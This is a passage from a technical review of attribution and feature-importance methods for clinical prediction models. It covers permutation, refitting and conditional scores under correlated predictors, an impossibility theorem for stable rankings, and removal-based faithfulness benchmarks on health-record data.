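where $x'$ is a randomly drawn patient, $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $f$ is the predicted curve. At each time, the scores add up to the difference between the patient's curve and the average curve.

A peak in the gradient of the survival probability midway through the follow-up is not evidence that the predictor matters more at that time. Suppose a predictor multiplies the hazard, the momentary risk of the event, by the same factor at all times. If $H(t)$ is the accumulated hazard, then $S(t) = e^{-H(t)}$, and the gradient of the survival probability with respect to the predictor is proportional to $-H(t)\,e^{-H(t)}$. The size of this expression is 0.09 when $H$ is 0.1, 0.37 when $H$ is 1, and 0.03 when $H$ is 5. The predictor has little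 effect on survival early on, when almost everyone is alive, or at the end, when almost nobody is. Langbein and colleagues found this arch shape in simulations with 10,000 patients whose predictors had constant effects. An analyst who wants to know when a predictor matters should look at the hazard.

In a second simulation, one predictor raised the hazard before time 2 and lowered it afterwards. The gradient curves showed this reversal for CoxTime and DeepHit but not for DeepSurv, which assumes that the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant and so cannot learn a reversal. The attribution correctly revealed this limitation of DeepSurv. It was imperfect for CoxTime, where some of the changing effect appeared in the other predictors' scores.

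Langbein and colleagues also compared GradSHAP(t) with SurvSHAP(t), an established method that estimates similar contributions by sampling. GradSHAP(t) was much faster with many predictors and accurate even with few integration steps. In a simulation with five predictors of increasing strength, both methods ranked the predictors in the correct order and almost identically. SurvLIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, gave a different ranking.

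They then trained a network on 1,239 samples from patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, using four clinical and genetic variables and microscope images. Mutations in IDH genes and the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 are both associated with a better prognosis. One patient, a 43-year-old man, had an IDH mutation but not the chromosome loss. His predicted survival was above average in the early months and below average later. The mutation's score stayed positive but shrank over time, while the image's score stayed negative. A single number per predictor would not have shown that the balance between them changed.

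When a hospital alert shows that a patient's risk score jumped overnight, the doctor wants to know what caused the jump. Integrated gradients can answer this if the analyst uses the patient's own earlier record as the baseline, because the attributions then add up to the rise in the score. Suppose the patient with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$ has an $x_3$ of 1 the next day, which raises the prediction from 1.4 to 2.6. With a baseline of zero, the new attributions are 1, 1 and 0.6, so $X_3$ gets the least credit. With the previous day as the baseline, they are 0, 0 and 1.2, so $X_3$ accounts for the entire rise. In a record of events, the baseline is a neutral vector for each new event and the previous day's vector for each old one. Old events can also receive some credit, because more time has passed since each of them, and a model that uses this time may change its prediction even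 if nothing new has happened.

Kapur and colleagues followed the scores second by second. During the transfer of a two-year-old, the score pushing the risk up rose sharply when the child's oxygen saturation dropped below 94%. In another stretch, three peaks in blood pressure coincided with three surges in the score. These displays could help a transport team see which reading is behind an alert. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the readings sensibly, because integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the reading's distance from the baseline. If the model uses a vital sign at all, a reading far from normal will usually get a large score, so the method itself produces some of the match between abnormal readings and high scores.

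## What correlated predictors do to the scores

In the three-predictor model, permutation importance ranks $X_3$ last, with scores of 2.00, 2.00 and 0.72 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, but refitting ranks it first, with scores of 0.19, 0.19 and 0.36. The reversal comes entirely from the correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Without it, refitting would give 1.00, 1.00 and 0.36, half the permutation scores, and the two rankings would match.

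Patient records contain many correlated predictors. Someone with diabetes tends to have a diagnosis code, a metformin prescription and a raised HbA1c, and each of the three carries much of the information in the other two.

### Impossible patients

An ordinary shuffle gives each patient somebody else's value for the shuffled predictor, regardless of the patient's other predictors. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that this can produce retired children. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

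In the three-predictor model, the difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 among real patients. Shuffling $X_1$ raises it to 1.41. About 34% of the shuffled patients have a gap between the two predictors that only 1 in 370 real patients reaches. This model has the true weights, so it predicts correctly even for these patients. A trained model has had few or no such patients to learn from, so its predictions for them depend on how the learning method extrapolates beyond the region that the training data cover.

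Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on 2,000 simulated cases with ten predictors. Five had a weight of 1, one had no effect, and the others had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Two of the predictors with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, and all the others were independent. Random forests and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three predictors with the same weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. Linear regressions ranked the predictors correctly, and so did all three kinds of model when there was no correlation. The error therefore appeared only when a flexible model was trained on correlated predictors.

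A second simulation shows how the error arises. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ had no effect but was strongly correlated with $x_1$. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same branch. Almost no cases have a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, so a branch that covers this corner must also include cases where both values are high or both are low. Trees that group the corner with the low cases predict too low an outcome. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into such corners, which changes their predictions and makes $x_2$ look important. In neural networks, the error arises differently. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on data of this kind differed more from one another farther from the data, and these erratic predictions also raise the loss after a shuffle.

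More data is enough only when the correlation is weak. At strong correlations, the pair's rank in Hooker and Mentch's simulations fell as the sample grew to 5,000 cases but stayed too high. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) had already identified a further problem with forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. The trees tend to choose correlated predictors for their splits, and the shuffle then gives those predictors a second advantage.

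Borgonovo and colleagues give an extreme example using real home prices in 506 districts around Boston. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of predictors. Under ordinary shuffling, the most important predictor was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so with this column shuffled the regression did far worse than a model that predicts the average price for every district. When they allowed only realistic shuffles, the score fell to 0.72, and access to motorways and the property tax rate ranked highest. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so unlike a regression with products, it can't predict a price outside their range.

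### Scores that come out too low

Refitting never shows the model an impossible patient, but it has the opposite fault of scoring $X_1$ and $X_2$ too low when they are strongly correlated, because each can stand in for the other. The score of each is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, which gives 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. At 0.99, an analyst who dropped every predictor with a score below 0.1 would drop both, raising the loss from 1.00 to 4.98.

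Permutation scores can also be too low if training spreads the weight over several predictors. Suppose a table contains ten copies of $X_1$ and the model gives each a weight of 0.1. Shuffling one copy raises the loss by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so the ten scores add up to 0.20, but shuffling all the copies together would raise the loss by 2.00. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of survival after organ transplants, cites a similar case in prostate cancer gene data, where many different combinations of genes could give the same prediction and each looked unimportant.

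Gradient-based scores depend on the model's weights as much as permutation scores do, although they don't involve shuffling values between patients. If a model spread its weight evenly over ten copies of a predictor, integrated gradients would give each copy a tenth of the credit. The signed scores at least add up to the difference between the model's output for each patient and its output at the baseline, whereas permutation scores have no such property.

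### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids the impossible patients by shuffling a predictor only among patients who are alike in their other predictors. Fisher and colleagues suggested one method, which predicts $X_1$ from the other predictors, shuffles the prediction errors among patients, and adds them back to the predictions. In the three-predictor model, the best prediction of $X_1$ is $0.9\,X_2$, and the prediction error, $R = X_1 - 0.9\,X_2$, has a variance of 0.19, which is also the refitting score of $X_1$.

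For the earlier patient with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$, whose outcome is 1.9, the guess for $x_1$ is 0.9 and the leftover is 0.1. If the shuffle replaces the leftover with another patient's −0.4, the new $x_1$ is 0.5, the prediction falls from 1.4 to 0.9 and the squared loss rises from 0.25 to 1.00. An ordinary shuffle could have given this patient an $x_1$ as low as −0.5, which fewer than one in a thousand patients with the same $x_2$ would have.

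For the average over patients, let $R'$ be the leftover that a patient receives. The model's error changes from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + R - R'$. The two leftovers are independent, so the loss rises by

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(R') = 2 \times 0.19 = 0.38$$

$X_2$ also scores 0.38, by symmetry. $X_3$ is independent of the other two, so its values can be shuffled across all patients, and its score stays at 0.72. Each of these scores is twice the refitting score. Hooker and Mentch prove this relation for linear regressions, up to a small term that vanishes as the sample grows. The factor of two has the same cause as in an ordinary shuffle.

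In practice, an analyst has to decide which patients count as alike. Strobl and colleagues compute the score for a forest conditionally on the values of the correlated predictors. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) adds a threshold for how strong an association must be before the method takes a predictor into account. Raising the threshold makes the result less like a conditional score and more like an ordinary one. The result also depends on how finely the analyst groups the patients. If the analyst shuffles $X_1$ separately among patients with above-average and below-average $X_2$, the variance of $X_1$ within each half is 0.48, so the score is 0.97. That puts $X_1$ above $X_3$, whereas an exact conditional shuffle puts it below.

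Shuffling leftovers can still produce impossible values. If a predictor lies between 0 and 1, adding a large leftover to a guess of 0.95 gives a number above 1. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by converting each predictor to a normal distribution based on the ranks of its values, shuffling the leftovers on that scale and converting back. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the predictors are jointly normal after the conversion. Diagnosis codes, which are either present or absent, don't fit that assumption well.

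Among Hooker and Mentch's ten predictors, the correct conditional score of each correlated predictor falls from 0.167 at zero correlation to 0.033 at 0.9, which is below the score of a predictor with half the weight. In tests, the new method came close to these values for linear regressions and neural networks, but its results varied more for random forests.

All these methods require a second model that predicts each predictor from the others. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou make this point in the subtitle of the 2021 journal version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, "there is no free variable importance". Conditional scores can also take a lot of computing. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) used forests of 5,000 trees and 2,000 cases for ordinary scores but cut these to 500 trees and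 500 cases for conditional ones.

### Scoring a group together

A conditional score gives little information about what $X_1$ and $X_2$ contribute as a pair. To measure that, the analyst has to treat them as one predictor. Removing both and refitting raises the loss by 3.80, which is the variance of $X_1 + X_2$ (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9).

The alternative is to shuffle $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, giving each patient both values from the same other patient. This preserves the link between the two predictors and creates no impossible combinations, and the loss rises by twice as much, 7.60. The single-predictor scores do not add up to this number. The ordinary permutation scores sum to 4.00 and the conditional ones to 0.76.

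| Procedure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.72 | 7.60 | How far the trained model relies on the column, including for unrealistic patients |
| Conditional shuffle | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 7.60 | How far the trained model relies on what the column adds to the others |
| Removal and refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 3.80 | How much worse a new model would do without the column |

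Suppose $X_1$ is body mass index and $X_2$ is waist size, both rescaled. A clinic that wants to stop measuring waists should use the refitting score, 0.19. A clinic that wants to stop recording both measurements should compare 3.80 with the 0.36 for $X_3$. An engineer worried that a faulty import might scramble the waist column in a running system should use the permutation score, 2.00, because the fault would produce the same unrealistic records as the shuffle.

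A high ordinary score for a predictor with no effect of its own is therefore not always a mistake. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, calls this behaviour "not outright wrong" because there are different concepts of importance. It warns, however, that the behaviour will surprise users of ordinary regression, where each weight describes a predictor with the others held fixed.

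Grouping also helps with very long lists of predictors. Blattmann, Katalinic and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies*, used 6,313 features to predict which of 3,890 heart-valve patients would return to intensive care. They warn that integrated gradients and SHAP (the family of scores that includes KernelSHAP) can both spread credit over correlated features, and they report importance for six categories of features. Laboratory measurements had the largest total share by every method, though they made up only 72 of the features. Because a category's total tends to grow with its size, the paper also gives the average per feature and the total relative to the number of features. Adding up attributions takes less computation than shuffling or removing each category, but it measures how credit is distributed in the existing model, not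 how much performance a new model would lose without that category.

### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Grouping two correlated predictors doesn't show which ranks higher, and often there is no good answer. In the running example, a model with weights of 1.2 for $X_1$ and 0.8 for $X_2$ has a loss of 1.008, hardly worse than the true model's 1.000. Its permutation scores are 2.83 for $X_1$ and 1.31 for $X_2$. Swapping the two weights reverses the ranking and leaves the loss unchanged. With 200 training patients, about one regression in five would put the weights at least 0.4 apart by chance. Conditional permutation doesn't help, because it gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores of 0.46 and 0.30 in the first model and 0.30 and 0.46 in the second.

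Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They start from a training procedure that can produce different models, for instance from different random seeds, and a score $\varphi_j(f)$ for each predictor $j$ in each model $f$. They then define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
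- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts one predictor above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes only that, for any two predictors $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, the procedure can produce one model that scores $j$ above $k$ and another that scores $k$ above $j$. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. In the proof, a complete ranking must order the pair, say with $j$ above $k$, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But a faithful ranking must put $k$ above $j$ for the second model, which is a contradiction. The researchers also had a computer check the proof in the language Lean.

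One fixed list can't match two models that disagree, so the assumption contains most of the conclusion. In practice, it matters how often retraining reverses a pair. Caraker and colleagues argue that reversals must happen when the predictors play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method is random and has no built-in preference between them. Reversals can't happen if the procedure always yields the same model, but in their tests this exception did not cover changes in the training data. A boosted-tree program with its random sampling switched off gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds, but training it on 50 different samples of the same data made 45 pairs of predictors unstable.

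In a survey of 77 public datasets, 20 boosted-tree models were trained on each dataset. In 52 of the datasets (68%), the order of at least one correlated pair was reversed in more than 10% of the models. Correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In a dataset on breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time. In data on 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable.

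On the breast tumour data, 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. Some of this instability has causes other than correlation. Each seed also changed which patients the researchers held out, and when they fixed the held-out set in a separate check with SHAP, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. Shuffling also adds noise, and predictors with almost no importance easily swap ranks.

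### How lopsided one model can be

For gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how far apart the scores of two equally useful predictors can be. Suppose the first tree happens to split on $X_1$. Once the model has used $X_1$, the part of $X_2$ that is still new has a variance of only $1-\rho^2$. The researchers assume that the later trees divide their splits between the two predictors in the proportion $1$ to $1-\rho^2$, and that a predictor's score is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of the scores is then

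$$\frac{\varphi_1}{\varphi_2} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that $X_1$ would get 84 of 100 splits and $X_2$ 16, a ratio of 5.3. The measured ratios were much smaller, at 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees with three levels. Part of the reason is that one split can capture at most 64% of the variance of a normally distributed predictor. Multiplying $\rho^2$ by a fitted factor of 0.60 gives a ratio of 1.95 for single-split trees, but the formula still fits deeper trees badly. The researchers describe the original ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

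Other methods divide the credit among correlated predictors differently. A lasso tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero, which makes the ratio of their scores infinite. The trees in a random forest train independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as trees are added. A forest may therefore score two correlated predictors almost equally, but Hooker and Mentch found that it can still rank both too high.

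### The ways out

Each option gives up one of the three properties. An analyst can give up stability and report the ranking of one model, which is reasonable when auditing a model already in use, as long as the analyst doesn't present the order of correlated predictors as a finding about the disease. An analyst can instead give up faithfulness by fixing an order in advance, but for two interchangeable predictors that order contradicts half of the models.

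Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average the scores over many independently trained models, so that interchangeable predictors end up nearly tied, and report the tie. This loses the order within the group, but that order would have changed with the next training run. They also suggest reporting one total for each correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable. Their claim that every method must fall on one side or the other covers only methods that output a definite ranking, which excludes confidence intervals for ranks, for example.

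A different kind of score helps only if the predictors have sufficiently different effects. Caraker and colleagues simulated two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and gradually increased the difference between their true weights. In one experiment, the order became stable once the weights were 1.1 and 0.9. In another, 19% of the comparisons still flipped when the weights differed by 0.7, so the threshold is uncertain. With equal weights, neither kind of SHAP score they tried gave a stable order.

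### A stroke study that relied on the shuffle

Some researchers choose permutation importance because they believe correlation among predictors doesn't affect it. Alotaibi, Moustafa and Abualloush (2026), in *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction*, predicted in-hospital deaths for 3,999 stroke admissions. Their first logistic regression used age, sex, diagnosis codes and length of stay. The second added eight probabilities extracted from the text of brain-scan reports, such as the probability that the report describes bleeding or swelling. They shuffled each predictor 30 times and measured the drop in AUROC, which was 0.091 for the diagnosis codes, 0.051 for swelling (edema) and 0.046 for infarct (tissue death from lost blood supply). They chose the method partly because they considered it "robust to multicollinearity" (strong correlation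 among predictors), and wrote that it isolates each predictor's unique signal.

An ordinary shuffle doesn't isolate the signal unique to one predictor. In the three-predictor model, it gives $X_1$ a score of 2.00, while the part that $X_1$ adds to $X_2$ scores 0.38. The stroke predictors probably overlap too, because a stroke diagnosis code often records whether the patient had a bleed or an infarct, and swelling and a shifted brain midline tend to occur together.

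In the study, adding all eight text predictors raised the AUROC by 0.058, from 0.558 to 0.616, but shuffling only two of them, one at a time, lowered it by a total of 0.097. This suggests that the predictors overlap but doesn't prove it, because drops in AUROC don't have to add up. Still, the shuffle scores can't equal what each predictor adds to the rest. In a further analysis that resampled the data and accounted for demographic variables, the average gain from the text predictors was −0.002, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.032. The text predictors may therefore add nothing as a group, which is hard to reconcile with a ranking that puts swelling and infarct second and third.

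Alotaibi and colleagues' use of logistic regression counts in their favour, because in Hooker and Mentch's simulations linear models didn't inflate the scores of correlated predictors as forests and networks did. But regression weights are still unstable when predictors are correlated, and the permutation scores change with them.

Akor, Olorunnisola and colleagues (2026) handled the same problem more carefully in *Machine learning prediction and calibration of cellulose-based solid-phase extraction performance for pharmaceuticals*, a study of how well laboratories extract traces of medicines from water. They describe permutation scores as sensitive to correlation and, where necessary, shuffled related variables together, such as the type and volume of the solvent. Researchers could do the same in the stroke study by shuffling its eight text predictors together, then shuffling those predictors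 and the diagnosis codes together.

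## How a ranking is tested against the model

A ranking that stays the same across training runs can still be wrong about the model. An analyst can check it by changing the inputs and running the model again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that read text, calls an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on the inputs it picks out. A ranking that puts hypertension first in a stroke model is plausible even if the model ignores hypertension.

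### Removing or keeping the top events

DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness with two numbers, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For one patient record, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the whole record and note the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Mark the top-ranked events, for example the top 10%.
3. Remove the marked events, run the model again and note how far the probability falls. This fall is the comprehensiveness.
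4. Put the marked events back, remove all the others and note the fall again. This fall is the sufficiency.

PyHealth, an open-source Python toolkit for clinical models, averages both numbers over several shares of the record, by default the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%:

$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p(r) - p(r\setminus r_q)\big], \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p(r) - p(r_q)\big]$$

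Here $r$ is the record, $r_q$ its top-ranked share, $p$ the probability of the class the model predicted from the full record, and $B$ the set of shares. A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The earlier model, with log-odds $-3 + 4a + 4b$, predicts a risk of 99.3% for a record of ten events in which only $a$ and $b$ affect the prediction. If a ranking puts $a$ and $b$ on top, removing the top 10% of events lowers the risk to 73.1%, and removing the top 20% lowers it to 4.7%, so the comprehensiveness at 20% is 0.946. Keeping only the top 20% leaves the risk at 99.3%, so the sufficiency is 0. A ranking with two irrelevant events on top has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.946.

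The test assumes that the probability falls because information was lost, not because the incomplete record is unlike those the model was trained on. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) points out that removal tests also assume a single set of important inputs. If the model can get the same information from either a diabetes code or a metformin prescription, a ranking that correctly puts one of them first gets no credit until both are removed.

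A developer can also inflate a ranking's score by exploiting how unusual inputs with missing words look. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that wraps a text classifier, detects such inputs and changes the prediction for them. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, the classifier's F-score stayed at 58.2, while the comprehensiveness of a random ranking of words rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

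### Masking tests and masking methods

If a test deletes one event, comprehensiveness is the resulting change in output, which is that event's leave-one-out score. No other ranking can therefore beat leave-one-out on this test. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues for this reason that such a test measures the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness. Integrated gradients get a similar advantage when their baseline is the neutral value that the test substitutes for removed events.

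Yeo and colleagues compared methods under all three of their ways of removing an event from an intensive-care record. They used 48-hour records from 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV, and trained five kinds of network to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than seven days. Their own method, the temporal island sparse autoencoder (TI-SAE), re-expresses a network's internal state as a dictionary of 1,280 patterns, each covering a few variables and stretches of time, and selects the patterns behind each prediction. DynaMask, one of the rival methods, learns a mask for each patient that shows which events matter most. These are the average comprehensiveness scores for a transformer that sorts values into bins:

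| Method | Event deleted | Value replaced by median | Value replaced by patient's nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| DynaMask | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Integrated gradients score well below attention when the test deletes events, but above every other method when it replaces values with medians. This is probably partly because Yeo and colleagues used the median as the baseline for integrated gradients. They chose it over a zero vector because it gave better faithfulness scores, and the median test moves each removed value to exactly that baseline.

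DynaMask shows the same effect more strongly. Yeo and colleagues matched its masks to the way each test removes events. On STraTS, a transformer that takes raw values as input, DynaMask scored 0.252 when the test deleted events, against 0.100 for the next best method. When the test replaced events with the nearest values, it scored 0.034, about half the score of integrated gradients.

TI-SAE's results need the same caution. Its selector is trained to keep the prediction when only the selected patterns remain and to change it when they are removed, which is close to what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. This objective can't fully explain the results, because applying it directly to the network's internal state worked poorly. TI-SAE led on four of the five networks with nearest values, the test Yeo and colleagues prefer, but on only one with medians, by 0.001.

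### Removing inputs and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018; not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch) uses retraining to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. Its procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with a fixed value, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated this for several shares, trained five networks each time and compared every method with a random ranking. Under ROAR, a ranking is better if accuracy falls faster as the share grows.

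Retraining greatly changes the result. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified 76.7% of test images correctly. Blanking out a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images. Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of the gradient, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better.

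Retraining creates a new problem when inputs are correlated, as the three-predictor model illustrates. Permutation importance ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ highest, so the test removes $X_1$ and then $X_2$. Refitting scores rank $X_3$ highest, so the test removes $X_3$ and then $X_1$.

| Removed | Loss, masked to the mean | Loss, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| $X_3$ | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 4.80 | 4.80 |
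| $X_3$ and $X_1$ | 2.36 | 1.55 |

A higher loss after removal means a better ranking. With masking, the permutation order gives the higher loss after one removal and after two. With retraining (ROAR), the refitting order gives the higher loss after one removal (1.36, against 1.19 for the permutation order), but the permutation order does after two (4.80, against 1.55 for the refitting order). Hooker and colleagues advise testing several levels of removal because accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone. They also acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one that produced the scores.

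In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) also found that the shape of the removed area leaks information that a retrained model can learn from. In patient records, this could happen if a method marked HbA1c tests mainly in patients with diabetes, since a retrained model could learn that a missing test means diabetes. Their alternative, ROAD, limits the leak and skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), both procedures still favour blurry attributions.

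*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) avoided leaks of this kind by removing the same columns from every row. It averaged each method's scores over the training data, replaced the top 5 to 50% of columns with their means and retrained the model. It compared methods by the area under the accuracy curve between 0 and 50% removal, where lower is better. One dataset recorded the income brackets of 45,222 people, and the other recorded whether 30,000 credit-card customers defaulted. The paper's own method, also called AGOP-IxG, is gradient times input with a filter that suppresses directions in which the model's gradients are usually small.

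| Method | Income | Credit default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

LIME fits a simple linear model around each prediction. Doubling an area gives the average accuracy over the curve, which ranges across the methods only from 78.8% to 80.1% on income and from 74.9% to 76.7% on credit. Gradient times input ranks second on one dataset and last on the other. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important predictors, but the comparison included no random ranking, so it can't show that any of them beats chance. The credit data are also a poor test because about 78% of those customers did not default, so a model that always predicted "no default" would have matched the original network's accuracy of 77.4%.

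### Planting a known answer

A researcher who writes the rule that generates the outcomes knows which predictors matter and can check whether a method finds them. Katakam did this with 20 predictors, only five or six of which affected the outcome, and compared each method's ranking with the true ranking for every case. The table gives the rank correlation with the true ranking and the share of credit that went to predictors with no effect, for a simple linear rule and for a rule built on products of predictors.

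| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: wasted credit | Products: correlation | Products: wasted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.53 | 40% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 30% | 0.43 | 54% |

AGOP-IxG ranks first here, though it ranked last on the income data under ROAR. Katakam attributes this to the method's focus on single predictions, whereas ROAR scores a ranking for the whole dataset.

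The planted answer is the right answer only if the model has learned the rule. On the product rule, the network predicted every training case correctly but only 84% of new ones. Katakam attributes the gap to random noise in the outcomes. But a network that reproduces noisy training outcomes has memorised some of them, and it may use the irrelevant predictors to do so. In that case, some of the "wasted" credit correctly reflects which predictors the network uses. Katakam scored only the test cases that the network got right, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

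Tests with planted answers can also reveal a bad baseline. *AttributionLab* (2023) used synthetic images with a very dark grey background. Integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures the change in the model's output, passed when their baseline was the same grey. Both failed when the baseline was black, the usual default, although a person could barely see the difference.

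*Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records* (Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison on health records, used the same approach. The team invented 45 types of event, 15 of them irrelevant, and gave combinations of the rest different chances of a bad outcome. Two severe events and one milder one gave a 90% chance, and two protective events gave a 10% chance. The team trained boosted trees and an LSTM, a network that reads events in order, on 21,000 invented histories, then counted how many of the planted events each method ranked at the top for each patient.

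For the LSTM, SHAP recovered 99% of the planted events when order didn't matter and 81% when it did. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer, did about as well. A simple form of attention recovered only 18% and 12%, even though the network with attention predicted well. SHAP on the boosted trees recovered 79% and 72%, but Cheong and colleagues scored the trees against all 30 informative event types, including absent ones, so these figures aren't comparable with the others. For the trees, the match with the planted events peaked at 0.76 in the 11th round of training and had fallen to 0.72 by the 19th, when the AUROC on validation data was highest. Choosing a model by its predictions alone therefore doesn't guarantee the best ranking.

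### A benchmark on MIMIC-IV

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on models that predict death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). For each task, they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), StageAttn (StageNet with an attention layer) and a transformer. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task and multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency to get a single score.

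| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Chefer's method weights a network's attention by its gradients, so it works only on the two models with attention. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline back through the layers in one pass. GIM adjusts the gradients for the way attention layers compensate when an input changes. Explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients took about a third less time than LIME, and Chefer's method was roughly 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues recommend Chefer's method for models with attention and integrated gradients for the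 rest.

Within this test, the evidence that integrated gradients beats the other general methods is solid. Chefer's lead over integrated gradients could be chance, because a method that was only equally good would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. LIME had only 200 altered samples per record, which may be too few for long records. The benchmark also relies entirely on removing inputs without retraining the model. PyHealth, in which Fan and colleagues built it, replaces removed inputs with zeros by default, and this could favour integrated gradients with a zero baseline. However, integrated gradients leads DeepLIFT by a wide margin. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026) gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60 for integrated gradients and 0.32 for DeepLIFT on a transformer that predicts mortality, with sufficiencies of 0.03 and 0.16.

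### Patients who change by the minute

Fan and colleagues' models make one prediction per sample, whereas a bedside monitor makes a new prediction every few minutes, each with its own attributions. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 interpretability methods to a transformer that predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours. The transformer updates its prediction every five minutes over seven days from 231 variables, so one patient has 465,696 values to score.

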